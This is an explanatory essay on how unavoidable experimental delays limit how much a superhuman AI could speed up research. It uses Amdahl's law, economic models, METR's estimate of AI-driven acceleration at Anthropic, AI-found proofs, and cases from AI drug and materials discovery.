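Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and Duraisamy applies the rule to science. Suppose that nobody can shorten a fraction *f* of a project's time, and that the rest of the work becomes *s* times as fast. The project then takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s* of its original time, so:

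total speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*f*. If unavoidable waiting takes up 20 percent of a project, the limit is fivefold. The table applies the formula to a project with two years of waiting and eight years of other work. In the last two rows, a better theory has made half of the waiting unnecessary.

| Unavoidable waiting | Speed-up of the other work | Total time | Total speed-up |
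|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10-fold | 2.8 years | 3.6-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 2.1 years | 4.8-fold |
| 2 years | unlimited | 2 years | 5-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 1.8 years | 5.6-fold |
| 1 year | unlimited | 1 year | 10-fold |

Once the other work is ten times as fast, halving the experiments helps more than speeding that work up any further. If theory removed nine tenths of the waiting for experiments, the limit on the overall speedup would rise to 50-fold. A superhuman mind would therefore gain more from learning which experiments it could skip than from thinking faster.

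Duraisamy guesses that AI could speed up about 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics but only 30 percent in commercial aviation. Those shares would limit the overall speedup to tenfold in mathematics and about 1.4-fold in aviation. Duraisamy accepts that these rough percentages could change once AI became capable enough. The aviation figure also covers retraining pilots and replacing fleets, which happen after engineers have learned how to build the aircraft.

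The formula limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. While waiting for mice to grow, a mind could work on a thousand other projects, so it might complete far more research each year even though every project took at least two years.

#### Moving money to the slow tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models research as many tasks performed by people or machines, where poor performance at one task holds back the whole project. Laboratories can respond to a bottleneck by spending more on it. For bottlenecks as strong as Jones thinks typical, the limit on the speedup becomes 1/*f*<sup>2</sup>, where *f* is now the share of spending on tasks that AI does not improve. One factor of 1/*f* arises because the improved tasks no longer hold the project back, and the other because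 the laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks.

Jones assumes that a third of research spending goes on equipment, buildings and other non-labour costs. Even if AI made all of that third infinitely productive, the rate of progress would rise only 2.25-fold, because researchers' own tasks would remain. If AI could do this for only half of that third, the rate would rise 1.44-fold.

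The limit is much higher if AI also takes over the researchers' tasks. If it did a quarter of them, progress could increase by a factor of up to 4, and if it did 90 percent, by up to 225. But these figures assume that all research equipment, such as telescopes and centrifuges, also becomes infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour spending went on things that AI could not improve, the limit of 225 would fall to about 18 under the same formula.

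Jones's estimate of how strong bottlenecks are comes from an earlier study that compared teams of people in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, so it may not describe what happens when machines improve. Jones also offers a simpler reason to expect strong bottlenecks. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

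The extra factor of 1/*f* applies only to delays that money can shorten. A laboratory can hire more technicians or buy a second microscope, but spending more doesn't make a mouse age faster.

### Can more thinking make up for slow experiments?

The philosopher Will MacAskill and a co-author think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that this would require research effort to grow roughly a thousandfold over ten years, or ten-thousandfold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which is far more than even the larger estimate requires.

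Multiplying by ten is justified only if extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, and under the bottleneck formula it often cannot. If unavoidable waiting takes up 20 percent of a project, no amount of extra thought can make the project more than five times as fast. The prediction therefore depends mainly on the pair's other arguments that the waiting is shorter than it looks or matters less.

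Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science may make up for slow ones in medicine. But those advances widen a particular drug's epistemic base only if they help explain why the drug works.

They also argue that when experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best ones and studying the results. AI could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. The search for one compound among 1,024 partly supports them. Good design cut the number of tests from 512 to ten, but further thought about the design did not reduce it any more.

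Finally, laboratories could run more experiments in parallel, first by bringing in more human workers and later by using robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double about every year. At that rate, yearly output would be about a thousand times as large after ten years. Growth on that scale could supply many more laboratories and would remove most shortages of equipment and skilled labor. But adding laboratories would not shorten the time needed to observe a drug's ten-year effects in patients.

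### Where the delays come from

The table separates the physical causes of delay from the institutional ones. A superhuman mind might get around either kind, but in different ways.

| Source of delay | Physical part | Institutional part | Possible ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of cells | Cells divide at their own pace | Usually small | Start with more cells, or use faster-growing ones |
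| Growth of animals | Animals take months to mature or fall ill | Approval for the experiment | Use tests on cells that predict the result |
| Human trials | Benefits and harms may take years to appear | Paperwork, recruitment and regulators' decisions | Find stronger drugs and earlier signs of their effects |
| Building instruments | Parts take time to make, assemble and test | Funding and permits | Use simpler designs and robot builders |
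| Scarce materials | Supplies are small or slow to make | Licences and trade restrictions | Find substitutes or use smaller samples |

A superhuman mind could shorten some experiments without making cells divide any faster. Growing a billion cells from one takes about 30 doublings. The bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, so this takes about ten hours. Many human cells need about a day for each doubling, so they take about a month. A scientist who only wants to copy a piece of DNA can put it in bacteria and save most of that month. Studying how human cells respond requires human cells, but starting with a thousand of them would save about ten days.

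Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the time that clinical trials take, but he puts more of it down to drugs that barely work, because small benefits are hard to tell from chance. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*<sup>2</sup> patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the usual spread between patients (the standard deviation). Each group needs 400 patients if *d* is 0.2, but 25 if *d* is 0.8. A mind that designed much more effective drugs could therefore make trials smaller without any change in the law.

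Stronger drugs would not make rare harms easier to find. Researchers need to treat about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. They would need fewer if they understood the drug well enough to predict which patients were at risk or to know where to look for early damage.

Regulators can move faster when a treatment clearly works. Amodei notes they approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and says two months would arguably have been enough. A superhuman mind could prepare the paperwork in minutes, but it couldn't decide for the public how much risk to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI should remain outside its control. Some institutional delays also protect people, as the caution that followed thalidomide was meant to do.

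Ageing is the hardest case on Amodei's list. He thinks AI might help double the human lifespan to about 150 years within a decade, but admits that nobody might know by then whether it had worked. To avoid the wait, researchers would need a biological sign that reliably shows how fast a person is ageing. They would also have to show that treatments that improve this sign make people live longer. Researchers could check treatments quickly in mice, which live for only two or three years, but a treatment that works in mice may fail in people.

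Scarce materials can also slow research. Many fusion experiments need tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that barely occurs in nature and decays by half about every 12 years. Most of the civilian supply comes from a few nuclear reactors. A superhuman mind could design experiments that used less tritium, or a reactor that made more of it from lithium, but someone would first have to build and run the reactor.

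### Building the next instrument

Mokyr's feedback loop includes delays like these, because people had to build better microscopes and vacuum pumps before they could see the facts that led to new techniques. Amodei draws a hopeful conclusion from the same pattern, quoting the biologist Sydney Brenner's view that science depends on "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order". If new instruments drive most of science and inventing them depends on ingenuity, a superhuman mind might contribute most by designing them.

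Lister's microscope gives Amodei some support. Opticians had been correcting telescopes in a similar way since the 1750s, so a better reasoner might have found Lister's arrangement of lenses well before 1830. Grinding the lenses and growing the microbes took only a small part of the century between those telescopes and Pasteur's work on germs, so better thinking could have greatly shortened the delay.

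In the equations used earlier to illustrate the loop, growth depended on √(*ab*), where *a* is how much techniques add to knowledge and *b* is how much knowledge adds to techniques. Suppose a superhuman mind made *b* a hundred times as large by turning every known fact into useful designs, but *a* stayed the same because nobody built new instruments. √(*ab*) would then rise only tenfold, whereas it would rise a hundredfold if *a* also became a hundred times as large. Both figures are generous, since the equations let knowledge improve techniques immediately and set no minimum time for building or observing anything.

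Those minimum times add up when thinking of one instrument requires a fact discovered with another. An electron microscope can show viruses that are too small for a light microscope. A superhuman mind in 1800 could not have designed an electron microscope from the evidence then available, because nobody had discovered electrons. Physicists identified them in 1897 by studying rays in glass tubes, after better pumps had let them remove nearly all the air. German engineers built the first electron microscope in 1931. A superhuman mind that joined the work in 1897 might have cut those 34 years to a few. One that started in 1800 would first have needed someone to build the pumps and tubes and observe what happened inside the tubes.

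## Where has AI research had to wait for experiments?

AI systems have advanced fastest in mathematics, which needs no experiments, and slowest in laboratory science, where people still have to make and test each drug or material. Research on AI itself falls in between, because its experiments run on computers. The bottleneck formula predicts this order, though the three fields differ in other ways that could also explain it.

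### Two proofs from 2026

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. In a grid with spacing 1, each point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1<sup>2</sup> + 8<sup>2</sup> and 4<sup>2</sup> + 7<sup>2</sup>. Shrinking a large grid until √65 becomes one unit therefore gives nearly 8*n* pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the total still grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> once *n* was large enough.

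An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof with comments by nine mathematicians. Each point on a grid corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system. The model instead kept the primes fixed, used ever larger number systems, and then projected the results onto the plane. The simplified proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but this is enough because the conjecture ruled out any fixed exponent above 1.

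Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asks whether the proof taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory is more useful in this kind of geometry than they had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

Most of the ideas behind the counterexample were already in print, but nobody had a reason to combine them because almost everyone believed Erdős. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks the right experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. Will Sawin adds that a specialist who did try would have seen a discouraging sign, since any single number system only reproduces Erdős's old result. Like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, the discovery drew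 on published work, but mathematicians could confirm it by checking the argument, without a clinical trial.

People then improved the proof. Sawin noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used many. The same month, Sawin (2026) gave the gain a definite size in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. By June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) was refining such bounds.

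The second proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) settled the question in September by proving that a singularity, a point where the equations "blow up", can form in a finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), the work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. The company could finish in about four days because nobody had to wait for a physical result.

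The proof adds much more to what people know about the equations than to what they know about water, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations stop describing them long before any speed becomes infinite. Somebody would have to measure a real flow to find out how closely it can approach such a breakdown.

Even in mathematics, human understanding can lag behind proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used several AI models to study the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had a proof on 15 August and a computer check a week later, but in September they were still struggling to make the proof readable.

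### Research on AI itself

AI researchers test an idea by training a model and measuring what it can do. This takes computing power and time, but they can try many ideas at once on small models, and they don't have to wait for anything to grow.

Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models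 from other developers.

METR tentatively judges that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

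If the estimate is right, AI must be far more than doubling the researchers' effective labour. Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more training compute and better software. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. To double total progress while training compute grows at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast, because ½ + (½ × 3) = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If this matters as much as their labour, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

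Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, puts the range at four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. On this account, the need to run experiments cancels much of the benefit of faster work, even when the experiments run on computers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Cotra and METR overlook the strong incentive a company has to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers suddenly work faster. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only 4.2 times as much if the company also doubles that compute. Tadepalli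 concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic went faster largely because it ran more experiments.

The amount of code researchers produce does not settle whether AI research has had to wait for experiments. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic could mean. If other work is the bottleneck, AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, but the extra code would be worth little. If extra code is very valuable, a much smaller increase in coding speed would produce the same rise.

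METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a randomised pilot, gives cleaner evidence about a narrower question. Participants used one of two Anthropic models to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. But a researcher can time a script at once, so the task involves little of the waiting that slows other research. The pilot also compares two AI models, so it does not show how long people would have taken without AI.

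### Drugs, materials and robot laboratories

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria. The DNA packs itself into shells that pick up tails from different viruses. Before the group published its findings, Penadés gave the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. Within two days it had ranked the group's answer first, with some help from one of the group's earlier papers, which contained part of the idea. Penadés could tell the answer was right only because his group had already done the experiments.

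Automated laboratories can shorten testing when each test is quick. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using one to find a cheaper way to make a protein with the contents of broken-up cells. The language model GPT-5 designed the experiments, and robots carried them out, trying more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The cost per gram fell to 40 percent below the previous best. This was a search for a better recipe, like Durand and Lesley's propeller tests, and it covered only one protein.

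#### Drugs in human trials

Drug trials are much harder to shorten. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design a drug against it, rentosertib. The company had a candidate drug by early 2021, after working for about 18 months and synthesising fewer than 80 compounds. The results of the first trial to test whether the drug helped patients appeared in June 2025.

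In that trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. The confidence intervals overlap (11 to 186 for the drug, −116 to 76 for the placebo). The result is promising, but groups this small can reliably detect only a very large benefit, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

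Design took 18 months, and testing then took more than four years. Even if the design had taken no time, the wait for trial results would have been only about a quarter shorter.

Longer trials can also overturn earlier results. The company Recursion used software to analyse images of diseased cells and found a use for a compound called REC-994. It then tested the drug in a year-long trial with 62 patients who had cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. Scans showed possible signs that the higher dose was shrinking the clusters. Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up did not confirm the trend.

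Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in first-stage trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In second-stage trials, which test whether a drug works, about 40 percent had succeeded, which is no better than usual. The second-stage sample was small, but the contrast fits Scannell's account of drug research. AI seems to have helped chemists design better molecules more than it has helped biologists decide which molecules in the body to target.

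#### Materials that turned out to be old

GNoME's 2.2 million crystals, which Mokyr praised in his Nobel lecture, were predictions. Its developers judged about 380,000 of them to be the most stable and reported that other laboratories had independently made 736. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

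In 2023 the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 predicted compounds and reported success with 41 in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined its X-ray data the next year and concluded that it had made nothing new. About two thirds of the claimed discoveries were probably known compounds in which similar atoms mix at random. The prediction software modelled each kind of atom as keeping to its own positions, so it listed an ordered version of a known compound as new. The automated analysis relied on the same mistaken assumption, so the robots' experiments did not correct it.

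Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes materials with a chosen property, had a similar result in 2025. Its developers asked for a compound with a bulk modulus, or resistance to squeezing, of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposed compounds and measured 169, about 16 percent too low. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that researchers had reported essentially the same compound in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data. The experiment therefore supported the prediction of the property but not the claim of novelty.

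MIT has no confidence in the data or findings of a widely cited 2024 study that reported much larger gains, according to a note now on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). In the study, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials when they used AI.

### Ideas waiting for a test

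Scientists describe a similar imbalance. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, writes that nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results.

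These are scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A longer list of ideas is not necessarily a problem. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI raises the number it thinks of from ten to twelve. After a year it will still have tested only 120 ideas, and 24 will be waiting. The laboratory gains a good deal if somebody can tell which 24 to leave out, though nothing if it picks at random. Scientists in the survey also reported a tilt towards safer questions, which gives some reason for concern about how they choose.

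How scientists use AI partly explains the pattern. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Faster reading can help scientists choose an experiment but not run it. Even so, 98 percent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

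### Extending the pattern to a much stronger mind

A superhuman mind would probably gain most where it could check its own answers by reasoning or computing, and would then have to wait for physical tests. It could still help medicine more than faster design would have helped rentosertib, mainly by choosing better tests. If 40 percent of drugs succeed in second-stage trials, five trials produce two successes on average. If a better understanding of disease raised the rate to 80 percent, five trials would produce four, so patients would get twice as many useful drugs even though each trial took as long as before.

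The comparison between fields is also weaker evidence than it looks that experiments slow research. Mathematics has no experiments, but it also has exact rules, a large written record and programs that can check a proof. AI companies have an obvious reason to automate AI research first, and they employ many people who understand it. Progress in laboratory science may therefore be slow partly because developers have put less work into automating it, or because current systems choose poor hypotheses. A more capable system would remove some of these obstacles without making any experiment faster.

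Recent forecasts have been too cautious about AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up engineering by a factor of about 1.6 but overall AI progress by only about 1.15. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, well below METR's figure. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

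Mathematics has moved just as quickly. In May, Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, since he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He suspected that AI might have an advantage only in certain kinds of problem, but bet that it would soon solve others that mathematicians could not dismiss as easier than expected. The Navier–Stokes proof came less than four months later.

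AI may also achieve less than these results suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Wood points out that we can't tell from a celebrated proof how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. An AI company loses little by discarding a hundred bad proofs, but testing a hundred drugs that fail would take thousands of patients and many years.

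Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A drug trial that started today and needed five years of follow-up would still have about four years left to run at that point, unless researchers had found a reliable earlier sign of its result.
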